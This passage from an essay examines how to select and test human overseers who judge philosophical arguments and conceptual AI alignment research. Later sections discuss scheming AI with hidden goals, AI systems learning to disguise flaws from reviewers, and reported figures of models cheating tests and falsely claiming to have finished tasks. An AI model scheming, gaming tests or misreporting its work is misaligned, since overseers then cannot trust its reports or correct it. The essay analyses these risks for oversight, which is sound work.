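The improvement follows from a standard formula. If a single grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With three graders and r = 0.69, this gives 3 × 0.69 / (1 + 2 × 0.69) = 0.87. Philosophers would probably agree less than these graders, because German lawyers learn a common step-by-step method for applying a statute to the facts. If a single philosopher had a reliability of only 0.4, an institution would need about ten of them to reach 0.87. Averaging also reduces only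 the errors particular to individual graders, so a mistake that all ten made would remain in the average.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) comes closer to the task of rating critiques. Scientists judged criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. For 27 papers, two experts judged the same criticisms. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

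Much of the 86% agreement could be due to chance. If two people each call about nine out of ten criticisms correct at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Another statistic, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.82 and 0.44. So it is hard to say whether the experts agreed more about correctness than about significance. But they clearly often disagreed about how much a criticism mattered, even in fields with experiments and data.

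The same problem affects the ratings of philosophical critiques. The average overall score in that dataset is only a little above 0.3, so raters who gave nearly everything a low score would be fairly close to one another. The ranking of critiques is more informative, because a judge gains nothing there by scoring everything low. Cooper and colleagues' second measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. The loss is 0 if a judge puts the two in the right order, and otherwise it is the gap between their true scores, so reversing a 0.8 and a 0.3 gives a loss of 0.5. With the average final ratings as the true scores, the raters' first ratings had losses of only 0.007 to 0.024. Random guessing has a loss of 0.173 on the full dataset, with Cooper's ratings as the true scores. The two sets of critiques differ, and the 52 critiques include few pairs about the same position, but it looks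 as if the raters mostly agreed, before they had talked, about which critiques were better.

New data on refereeing in philosophy may be harder to interpret, because two reports may agree only because the same AI model wrote both. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI now writes some referee reports and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. AI reviews of the same paper were almost 9% more similar to one another than human reviews were. AI reviewers also tended to reuse questions that fit any paper, such as how sensitive the method is. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared habits rather than the quality of the paper.

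*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar when three AI models and three people assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models' assessments were consistent with one another but followed a pattern that didn't match the people's.

### How close did AI judges come?

Cooper and colleagues also had AI models rate the critiques. Their paper is dated September 2025 but appeared only in July 2026, so the models tested are now old. On the ranking measure, GPT-5 did best with a loss of 0.080, a little less than half that of random guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.158. On the distance measure, GPT-5 was 0.208 away from Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld on the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

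The models' mistakes were sometimes basic. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, on the grounds that a report of a moral belief covertly introduces an "ought". Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes made their judgments worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that AI companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. An exam for human overseers raises the same worry, though newer models may have overcome the problem.

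If newer models score better, their scores will become harder to interpret. A model that notices a real flaw Cooper missed will lose points for it, so the measure can show that a model judges as well as the raters, but not that it judges better. Cooper checked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges, which should catch some of the flaws she missed but could also make her ratings more like theirs.

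More recent studies of related tasks have mixed results. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), AI models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with an expert's ratings of counterarguments less than students did. But there was only one expert, so the students may just have shared that person's standards. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had models read judges' opinions and describe each judge's legal philosophy along fourteen dimensions. The best models agreed with legally trained people almost as well as those people agreed with one another. But the task was to recognise a philosophical view, which a person can do well without being able to judge the arguments for it.

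*BenGER* reports that an AI judge's grades correlated with the average human grade at 0.76 for solutions written by people, but only at 0.64 for solutions written by AI. This result matters more for oversight, since overseers will increasingly be judging AI work. However, with 30 human solutions and 15 AI ones, the difference could easily be chance.

### A contest with philosophers as judges

Prize competitions may also provide evidence, because several people read the same essays. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* contains separate comments by judges on essays that won top prizes. The judges included Nguyen, who also rated critiques for the dataset, and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley.

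The judges agreed fairly well about the faults of Thane Ruthenis's essay defining philosophy. Saad and Manley both thought the definition covered only one part of what philosophers do, and Nguyen and Saad both urged people to read the essay critically. The judges agreed less about an essay by Rudolf Laine, which explained wisdom largely as the product of past experience rather than fresh deliberation. Saad was persuaded that this distinction explains much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence, but Manley argued that what makes a judgement wise has more to do with deliberate reasoning. Laine's essay won a top prize despite this disagreement about its central argument. However, the judges had met to discuss the entries, and without separate scores, we can't tell from their comments how much they agreed beforehand.

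The first AI Philosophy Competition could provide better data. Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore and Elliott Thornley organised it "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, though people could guide it, and each essay needed a report on how it was made. The winner gets $3,000. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Herman Cappelen and at least nine other philosophers, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

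To show how well the judges agreed, the organisers would have to publish each judge's scores from before any discussion, with at least two judges for each essay. Readers could learn almost nothing about agreement from a list of winners. The scores should also cover the essays that did badly, because judges can easily agree that a competent essay is better than a confused one, and scores for the finalists alone would make them look less reliable than they are. Readers could then see whether a dozen well-known philosophers agree as well as six people who had worked out their scoring rules together.

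The judges will know that AI wrote most of every essay, which may affect their standards. In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), Weinberg describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as they assessed anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see what the answers lacked, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met them.

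Another new prize could help to separate these explanations. The Marc Sanders Foundation will run a one-time prize for essays in the philosophy of mind, written with or without AI (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Authors must remove anything that would reveal whether they used it. If the foundation recorded judges' guesses about whether AI was used, along with their scores, it could check whether judges give lower scores to essays they suspect AI helped write, including when they are wrong.

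## Can good judges be recognised where no answer is known?

When two overseers score the same argument differently, the institution has to decide which of them to trust. The institution is then what Goldman calls a novice, someone who must choose between rival experts without relying on any opinion of their own about the subject. A juror has the same problem when two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed.

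Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows novices that she knows something they don't. Verdicts on philosophical arguments can't later be checked in this way, and tests with an answer key cover only part of an overseer's job, so the institution also needs other evidence.

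Novices usually can't judge the experts' premises, but they can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more. This evidence is weaker in philosophy, where people can nearly always reply by rejecting a premise.

A candidate's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An overseer who will earn more if an AI company releases its model could be biased in the same way. But many people with nothing to gain are poor judges, so this check can only rule candidates out. Goldman adds that novices will struggle to notice a bias that affects a whole field.

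### Credentials and reputation

A degree in philosophy shows that established philosophers approved of someone's work. Goldman therefore treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Examiners certify a student when she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. If the examiners are wrong about these, the people they certify are wrong too.

Among philosophers, the prestige of a degree depends on the department that awarded it. In *Prestige Bias*, De Cruz examined 1,254 philosophers who got permanent or tenure-track jobs between 2012 and 2017. She measured prestige with the Philosophical Gourmet Report, in which selected philosophers rank departments. The top 20 departments hired 97 of them. Of these, 88 had a PhD from a top-20 department, 8 had one from a lower-ranked department and only 1 had one from an unranked department, although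 unranked departments had trained 31% of the full sample.

De Cruz accepts that her figures can't rule out the possibility that top departments simply admit the best students, and turns to studies of other disciplines. Among sociologists, the prestige of a person's PhD department had a large effect on where they got a job but only a small effect on how much they later published. In management, graduates of top departments got more prestigious first jobs than other graduates with equally strong publication records. This suggests that hiring committees overrate prestige as a sign of future productivity. But none of these studies tested whether people with prestigious degrees judge arguments more accurately. De Cruz concludes only that the correlation between prestige and quality is unreliable.

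Later success is weak evidence that a committee chose well, because the job itself can contribute to that success. De Cruz imagines Chris and Daryl, who apply for the same job at a research university. Chris gets it, along with research leave and money for conferences, while Daryl teaches eight courses a year on short contracts. Five years later Chris has published much more, but Daryl might have done just as well in Chris's job. An institution that gives its chosen overseers more training and more interesting work could likewise credit its selection process for success that may have come from those advantages.

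Prestige can also affect how good someone's work seems. According to De Cruz, assessors of British research gave far higher scores to work from well-known universities than to equally cited work from newer ones. Levy (2023) argues that knowing an argument's author or place of publication changes how good it seems to readers, and that this is sometimes appropriate. It is not appropriate when the aim is to test whether the author deserves her reputation, so an institution that asks for samples of work should remove the names first.

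Few candidates will forge a degree, but people can acquire prestige without good judgement. Several elite American universities, for example, favour the children of former students in admissions. Other people may just make a good impression. *Like the Oscars, #PhilosophySoWhite*, an opinion piece about the profession in the Daily Egyptian, suggests that philosophers' central skill may be "seeming smart".

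### Scoring the same argument twice

Even if nobody knows what score an argument deserves, an institution can check whether a judge gives it the same score twice. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* explores a measure that uses this idea, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index. A good judge should give different scores to different items and similar scores to the same item on different occasions. The index combines these two requirements:

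index = variation between different items ÷ variation between repeated judgements of the same item

Suppose three judges score a good, a middling and a bad argument out of ten, and score them again a month later.

| Judge | Good argument | Middling argument | Bad argument | Variation between arguments | Variation between repeats | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8, 9 | 6, 5 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
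| Erratic | 8, 4 | 3, 7 | 5, 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Backwards | 2, 1 | 4, 5 | 8, 7 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The careful judge's average scores for the three arguments are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, and her overall average is 5.5. The three averages differ from it by 3, 0 and −3, and the squares of these differences add up to 18. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of arguments) and multiplying by 2 (the number of scores per argument) gives 18. Each single score is 0.5 away from her average for that argument, so the six squared differences add up to 1.5. Dividing by 3, one for each repeated argument, gives 0.5. Her index is the first result divided by the second, 18 ÷ 0.5 = 36.

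The backwards judge has the same index, although she puts every pair of arguments in the wrong order. Someone who scored arguments by counting their words would have an infinite index, because her scores would not vary at all between repeats. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

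The index predicts accuracy on some tasks with known answers. Among twenty students who added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, those with a higher index tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was about 0.5, where 1 would mean that the index and accuracy ranked the students identically. The correlation was 0.68 for twelve experienced golfers putting at a target.

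Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had less success with the index in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, where they asked people to rate the risks of flying in various kinds of weather. Scores were unrelated to flight experience, and qualified pilots did not score significantly higher than student pilots or geography students. The qualified pilots distinguished most between the situations, but the geography students were the most consistent.

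Consistency is a good sign of accuracy when most mistakes are slips. Someone who adds in a hurry makes different slips each time, so a person whose answers vary little is probably close to the truth. But philosophical mistakes may be more stable. If an overseer thinks that honesty means only asserting what one believes, she will wrongly accept the original honesty test every time she sees it.

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. Suppose a judge scores fifty arguments twice, and the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.36. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, neither set can correlate with the true quality of the arguments at more than √0.36 = 0.6. So an institution can rule out very erratic judges without knowing how good any of the arguments are.

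A candidate who expects this test can memorise her scores or follow a simple rule, such as counting words. Pauley and colleagues changed their procedure for a second study to reduce people's reliance on memory. An institution could retest candidates after several weeks with the names, wording and order of the arguments changed, which would also reveal order and framing effects. It could also include pairs of arguments that look alike except that one contains a planted error, to catch candidates who score by word count.

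### Agreeing with other judges

An institution could also prefer judges whose verdicts usually match other people's. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can work. Suppose a judge and a colleague each give yes-or-no verdicts and are independently right with probabilities a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The table shows how often two judges would agree with colleagues of different quality.

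| How often the colleague is right | Agreement with a judge who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with a judge who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |

When the colleague is right more than half the time, the better judge agrees with her more often, but when she is right less than half the time, the worse judge does. An institution may not know how often any one colleague is right, so Kurvers and colleagues compare each judge with all the others. This works if the others are right more than half the time on average and their mistakes are not correlated in a way that distorts the comparison.

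In four sets of decisions with known answers, people who agreed more with the others tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists looking for breast cancer, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists looking for skin cancer, 0.84 for 90 people forecasting world events, and 0.84 for 99 people saying which of two cities was larger. Comparing 20 to 30 decisions per person was enough to pick out the better judges. The best judges made similar decisions, while the worst made many different mistakes.

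These results are impressive, but the method didn't help with the cases that most people got wrong, because the people who agreed most with others were no more likely to be right on them. An institution that wants people who notice what everyone else has missed would need a different way to identify them.

It is also unclear whether philosophers are right more than half the time, as the method requires. Of those who take a side on Newcomb's problem, either 56% or 44% are right. The method would favour the worse judges if the figure is 44%, and would only slightly favour the better ones if it is 56%. In the second case, a judge who is right 80% of the time would agree with a typical colleague on 53.6% of such questions, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 51.2%. With 30 questions and one colleague, chance typically shifts the rate of agreement by about nine percentage points.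 Comparing each judge with many colleagues would help if the colleagues made independent mistakes. Verdicts on arguments may be more suitable than verdicts on conclusions, since the raters in the study by Cooper and colleagues agreed fairly well about arguments, but nobody has shown that such verdicts are usually right.

Shared mistakes can make the method fail even if the average judge is better than chance. Suppose ten overseers judge twenty arguments, ten of which depend on whether it is honest to mislead people with true sentences. Seven of the overseers learned from the same teacher that it is honest, and they get all ten of those arguments wrong. The other three overseers get everything right. Average accuracy is 65%, well above chance. But each of the seven agrees with the other overseers 83% of the time on average, and each of the three only 61%, so an institution that selected for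 agreement would choose the seven less accurate overseers. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can break the link between agreement and accuracy, though they found no sign of them in their data.

Goldman describes an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose an argument is equally likely to be good or bad, and a critic who is right 70% of the time rejects it. The probability that it is bad rises to 70%. If a second, equally reliable critic independently rejects it too, the probability rises to about 84%. But if the second critic only repeats the first, it stays at 70%, no matter how many others do the same. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to share the first person's view when it is true than when it is false. Someone who reads the first critic's reasons and looks for problems with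 them can meet this condition without assessing the argument from scratch.

A candidate can fake agreement by guessing what the other judges think. This may be hard, since the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed were often wrong about their colleagues' views. But guessing is easy for well-known arguments with a textbook verdict, so the test should use new arguments. Telling candidates that agreement earns points would also encourage honest people to suppress their most useful objections.

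### Answers more popular than people expect

A different method can favour a minority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. The paper begins with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, while those who say no probably know about Harrisburg and expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore turns out to be more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it.

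To see why this might work in general, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these two figures but not which applies, so they predict that the share saying yes will be somewhere in between. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% say yes, which is less than predicted, so the method correctly gives "no". If it is the capital, 90% say yes, which is more than predicted, so the method correctly gives "yes". A majority vote gives "yes" in both cases.

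Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The artworks show how it can recover specialised knowledge that a majority vote misses. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a work worth $100,000 was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this for only about 10% of such works. Because everyone expected few votes for a high price, a high price needed only about 25% of the votes for the method to choose it.

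The quality of the crowd still matters. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* compared several ways of combining people's predictions. Among 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the surprisingly popular method was less accurate than a simple vote, but among people who had done well on a knowledge test, it was the most accurate method. The self-described experts' combined predictions were also worse than the whole sample's, which is a reason not to use confidence as a marker of good judgement.

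This method can also help to choose people, not just answers. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how likely a statement was to be true and what average probability others would give. They gave more weight to people whose own answer was further from their prediction of the average. Suppose three people give an argument a 90%, 40% and 30% chance of being sound, and each expects an average of 40%. Their weights are in the ratio 50 : 0 : 10, so the weighted average is 80%, compared with an ordinary average of 53%.

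In an experiment with 459 people and 500 school science statements, this method beat the ordinary average by about 6 points on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100. This suggests that the people it gave more weight tended to know more. But the experiment compared combined forecasts, so it doesn't justify hiring individuals on this basis.

The method has trouble telling an informed minority from a misled one. Suppose 30% of overseers belong to a school that wrongly considers true but misleading statements honest, and everyone expects only 15% to hold this view. The school's answer is then surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues recognise that their method finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

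People's predictions can also be wrong for irrelevant reasons. More philosophers accept the analytic–synthetic distinction than their colleagues guessed, so by this method the distinction is real. Perhaps it is, but their colleagues may have guessed too low because they had an outdated picture of the profession, in which case the wrong guess is no evidence for the distinction.

Someone who wants a particular answer to win can help it by predicting that few people will choose it. With the weighting used by Martinie and colleagues, a candidate can gain influence by claiming to expect everyone else to disagree. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions about others and answers that are more common than people predicted. In theory, honest people get the highest scores. *Whose data can we trust* reports that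 researchers have used it successfully both where they knew the truth and where they didn't. But even if the rule worked perfectly, it would only get overseers to say what they believe, and their beliefs could be wrong.

### Open-mindedness and changes of mind

Smith's worry about myside bias is a reason to look for people who are unusually good at resisting it. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term "actively open-minded thinking" for the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and considering it fairly. Psychologists usually measure this habit with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether people should consider evidence that conflicts with their beliefs.

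In the Good Judgment Project, people with higher scores on such a questionnaire made slightly more accurate forecasts, but how often people revised their forecasts was a better predictor of accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that habits of thought matter, but it may not apply to philosophy. Frequent revision helps forecasters partly because new information keeps arriving, such as polls before an election, and a philosopher who keeps reconsidering free will has no similar supply of new evidence.

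The questionnaire is also very easy to fake, because anyone applying to be an overseer will say that people should consider opposing evidence. A better test would be to ask candidates to score an argument, show them an objection, and let them revise the score. If half the objections are sound and half contain planted errors, the institution can compare how much candidates change their scores in each case. Someone who lowers her score by 0.4 after a sound objection and by 0.05 after a bad one is responding to reasons. Someone who lowers it by 0.4 both times is easily swayed, and someone who never changes it is stubborn. However, candidates could pass by being good at spotting planted errors, which the institution can test more directly.

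Without such a comparison, a change of mind is hard to interpret. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments might have given good reasons for rating Switch differently, even though the order of the cases had influenced them. Public changes of mind like Frank Jackson's are better evidence, but there are too few of them to use in hiring. If institutions began to reward them, philosophers could also defend a view just to abandon it later.

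Another habit is stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts the statement. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed testing this with an "ideological Turing test". A utilitarian, for example, answers questions as if she were a Kantian, and real Kantians try to tell her answers from those of other Kantians. She passes if they do no better than chance. The test is useful here because it can be scored without knowing whether utilitarians or Kantians are right. It also measures a skill overseers need, since they can't properly judge an argument they misunderstand.

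However, there seems to be no good evidence that people who pass such tests reach more accurate conclusions. A novelist might imitate a Kantian perfectly without being able to tell whether any of the Kantian's arguments work. Candidates would also have to take the test under supervision, because a language model can write a convincing imitation in seconds.

### How the markers compare

The table ranks the markers by how well they have predicted accuracy where people could check it. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because the studies used different tasks and measures of success.

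| Marker | Evidence from tasks with known answers | How it could mislead in philosophy | How a candidate could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | Correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 with accuracy in four datasets | Favours the largest group that shares a mistake | Guess the usual verdict |
| Gap between own answer and expected answers | Improved combined forecasts on 500 statements | Favours misled minorities | Claim to expect disagreement |
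| Consistency | Correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7 in two small tests, but no link with flight experience | Rewards stable mistakes | Memorise scores or follow a simple rule |
| Open-mindedness and changes of mind | Some link with accuracy in forecasting | Rewards people who are easily swayed | Give the expected answers |
| Stating an opponent's view | No good evidence | Rewards imitation | Use a language model |
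| Credentials and prestige | Small effect on later productivity among sociologists, with no test of accuracy | Rewards orthodoxy and connections | Acquire prestige in other ways |

Credentials come last because nobody seems to have tested them properly in this way. They may still be useful. An institution could combine several markers, but some of them conflict. Agreement favours people who think like their colleagues, while the gap between a judge's own answer and the answer they expect from others favours people who believe they think differently. Consistency is best used to exclude erratic judges before applying either marker.

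### Who judges the people who choose the markers?

Whoever decides which markers count may have poor judgement too. To find out whether a marker works for philosophy, a committee would check whether good philosophers score well on it, but it would first have to decide who the good philosophers are. If the committee consisted of the seven students of the mistaken teacher, it would choose people who think as they do, and would find that agreement with the seven is an excellent marker. Appointing a second committee to select the first would not solve the problem, because the second may also have poor judgement.

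Goldman explains how other fields can escape this regress. Once someone has a proven track record, it is reasonable to give some trust to the people she trains and to those she rates highly. In astronomy, this chain of trust can begin with a person whose eclipse predictions came true, but in philosophy it may begin with someone who was merely influential. An article by the American Association of University Professors warns of a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which faculty from elite universities train and evaluate the next generation and also set the standards of quality.

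A committee that selects overseers doesn't have to judge arguments as well as the people it is looking for, just as a football scout can recognise a better player than he ever was. But the scout learns over time which signs to trust by watching whether the players he recommends win matches. The committee gets no such results on the conceptual questions themselves.

An oversight process could start with tests that have an answer key and let the people who do well on them help choose the other judges. The test results would give it grounds for choosing the first judges, but only for the skills those tests measure.

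An institution can also check how much the selection depends on who makes it. It could appoint two committees that disagree about major philosophical questions, give both the same anonymous work by fifty candidates, and ask each to pick ten without consulting the other. If they chose at random, they would agree on about two people. If they agreed on seven, shared doctrine would be an unlikely explanation, though both committees might still have mistaken fluent prose for good philosophy.

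## What does conceptual alignment research demand of its overseers?

Whether a committee has chosen good overseers depends partly on the work those overseers must judge. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and researchers can check much of it with experiments. In a 2025 essay on handing this research over to AI systems, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

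| Kind of research | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Training a model to cheat less often on a test |
| "Normal science" | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe to release |

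Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if no test is available by the time someone has to decide whether to rely on it, regardless of how hard the research is to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it with observations and mathematics. Research can also become testable later. For example, people argued about whether AI systems might deceive their trainers long before any system was capable enough for an experiment.

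Carlsmith considers thinking and arguing a weak way to evaluate research, mainly because disagreements persist so much more in philosophy and politics than in the sciences. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true, but he still sees their disagreement about quality as a reason for pessimism. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is any good.

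Knowing who produced the research can make up for some of this weakness. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented one so good. If the suspect were far cleverer than other people, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, readers of a human colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right. They know much less about what an AI system was trying to do, so they have to find more of the faults by examining the work itself.

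Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. They could start with experimental work, which they know how to check, and use the resulting AI researchers to find better ways of evaluating arguments. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see what kinds of AI assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that they can get this far without major conceptual advances.

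This plan makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to make a conceptual judgement before relying on the AI researchers. Carlsmith accepts that combining many experimental results into a verdict on a system's safety is partly a conceptual task. As with an exam for overseers, success at finding planted mistakes may not carry over to judging disputed premises.

### Two judgements an overseer might face

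Researchers sometimes train a model, called a "model organism", to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. Suppose a new method finds the hidden goal in 19 out of 20 model organisms, and then finds nothing in the system that a company wants to release. Anyone can check the count, but the overseer has to decide whether a planted goal is similar enough to one that a system might pick up by accident during training. If accidental goals look different inside a model, the method could miss all of them.

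The other judgement is about manipulation. Suppose a company has told an AI adviser not to manipulate people. The adviser can predict that a patient will accept a treatment if she hears about the benefits first, and refuse it if she hears about the risks first. It has to start with one of them, so is it manipulating her whichever order it chooses, or only if it chooses the order for its effect on her decision? In his essay on AI systems that do philosophy, Carlsmith argues that people poorly understand the line between manipulating someone and respecting their autonomy. He expects highly capable systems to face such cases constantly, because they will predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. An overseer reviewing a proposed rule against manipulation has to think of these cases and decide whether the rule handles them.

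Asking people won't always settle whether the adviser's conduct is manipulative. The adviser may foresee that people will call its conduct manipulative under one description of the situation and acceptable under another. Philosophers' answers to the disease problem suggest that experts' judgments would also depend on the description.

Carlsmith's standard for such questions is what people would endorse on reflection. To meet it, an AI system must be able to work out what people would endorse and be disposed to act on it. He expects advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually, so he worries more about the disposition. If a system writes an excellent essay on manipulation, its overseer learns that it understands the concept, but not whether it will refrain from manipulating people.

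An overseer who disagrees with the system about a case may be right, or she may hold a view that she would give up after more thought. The lack of feedback makes it harder to tell which than in some other conceptual disputes. In those disputes, Carlsmith points out, people can at least compare old forecasts with what happened and check whether earlier safety arguments held up when the stakes were low.

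He doesn't think everything depends on getting philosophy right. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or escape from its developer's control, and mistakes about borderline cases often matter little. He suggests first building systems that avoid the obvious dangers, and then using them to help with subtler questions. Questions about manipulation are harder to postpone, because the systems that help with the research may be able to manipulate the researchers.

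### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people estimate the probability that the next is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If one estimate is too optimistic, people may release a scheming system and let it help assess its successor.

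Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could define what a bus looks like, but people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One of their main examples is working out what an experiment implies about a system's safety.

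Scientists have often got such judgements wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. But they could keep running experiments until they found the mistake, whereas people who wrongly believe that a powerful AI system is safe may not get the chance to correct theirs.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. One reason is that developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, which teaches the systems to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

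Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers, 80 with an obvious flaw and 20 with a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 of the 100 flawed papers. If training on their ratings removes flaws at the same rates, 8 papers with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would then find only about 9 of these 26 flawed papers, or 35% instead of 74%.

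The training has still helped, because only 17 flawed papers get past the reviewers instead of 26. But this gain disappears if the system also writes about one and a half times as many papers. Worse, the system might learn to disguise its obvious flaws instead of removing them. An institution that tested its overseers on the first set of papers would greatly overestimate how many flaws they will catch in the second. The same could happen with any exam that uses mistakes from human work.

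AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that tests whether another model is scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to that model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Anyone who notices the mistake can correct it, but years of refereeing human work don't prepare an overseer to check for it. Eventually the arguments for a system's safety may rely on concepts that no human can follow, so even the best overseer couldn't check them directly.

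There is already plenty of evidence that AI systems produce bad work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these failures, so the figures don't show how often reviewers would miss subtler ones. The claim that reviewers would miss them is a prediction, though a plausible one given how the training works.

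### Ten papers that share one assumption

An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion from a group of papers even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of AI behavior, the "persona selection model". Roughly, it holds that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them.

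Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so suppose there is a 20% chance that the new system is scheming. Suppose also that each paper reports a test that always clears a system that isn't scheming, but wrongly clears a scheming system half the time. The new system passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing them all. Out of 10,000 situations like this one, the system would be scheming in 2,000 and would pass in about 2 of those. It would also pass in all 8,000 where it isn't scheming. So a system that passes has a 2 in 8,002 chance of scheming, or about 0.02%.

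Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten tests clear every system. The scheming system then passes in 10% of the 2,000 situations because the theory is wrong, and in about 2 more by luck. The system is therefore scheming in roughly 202 of the 8,202 situations where it passes, or 2.5%. The risk is a hundred times as high as it seemed, and even a thousand papers of the same kind would leave it at about 2.4%.

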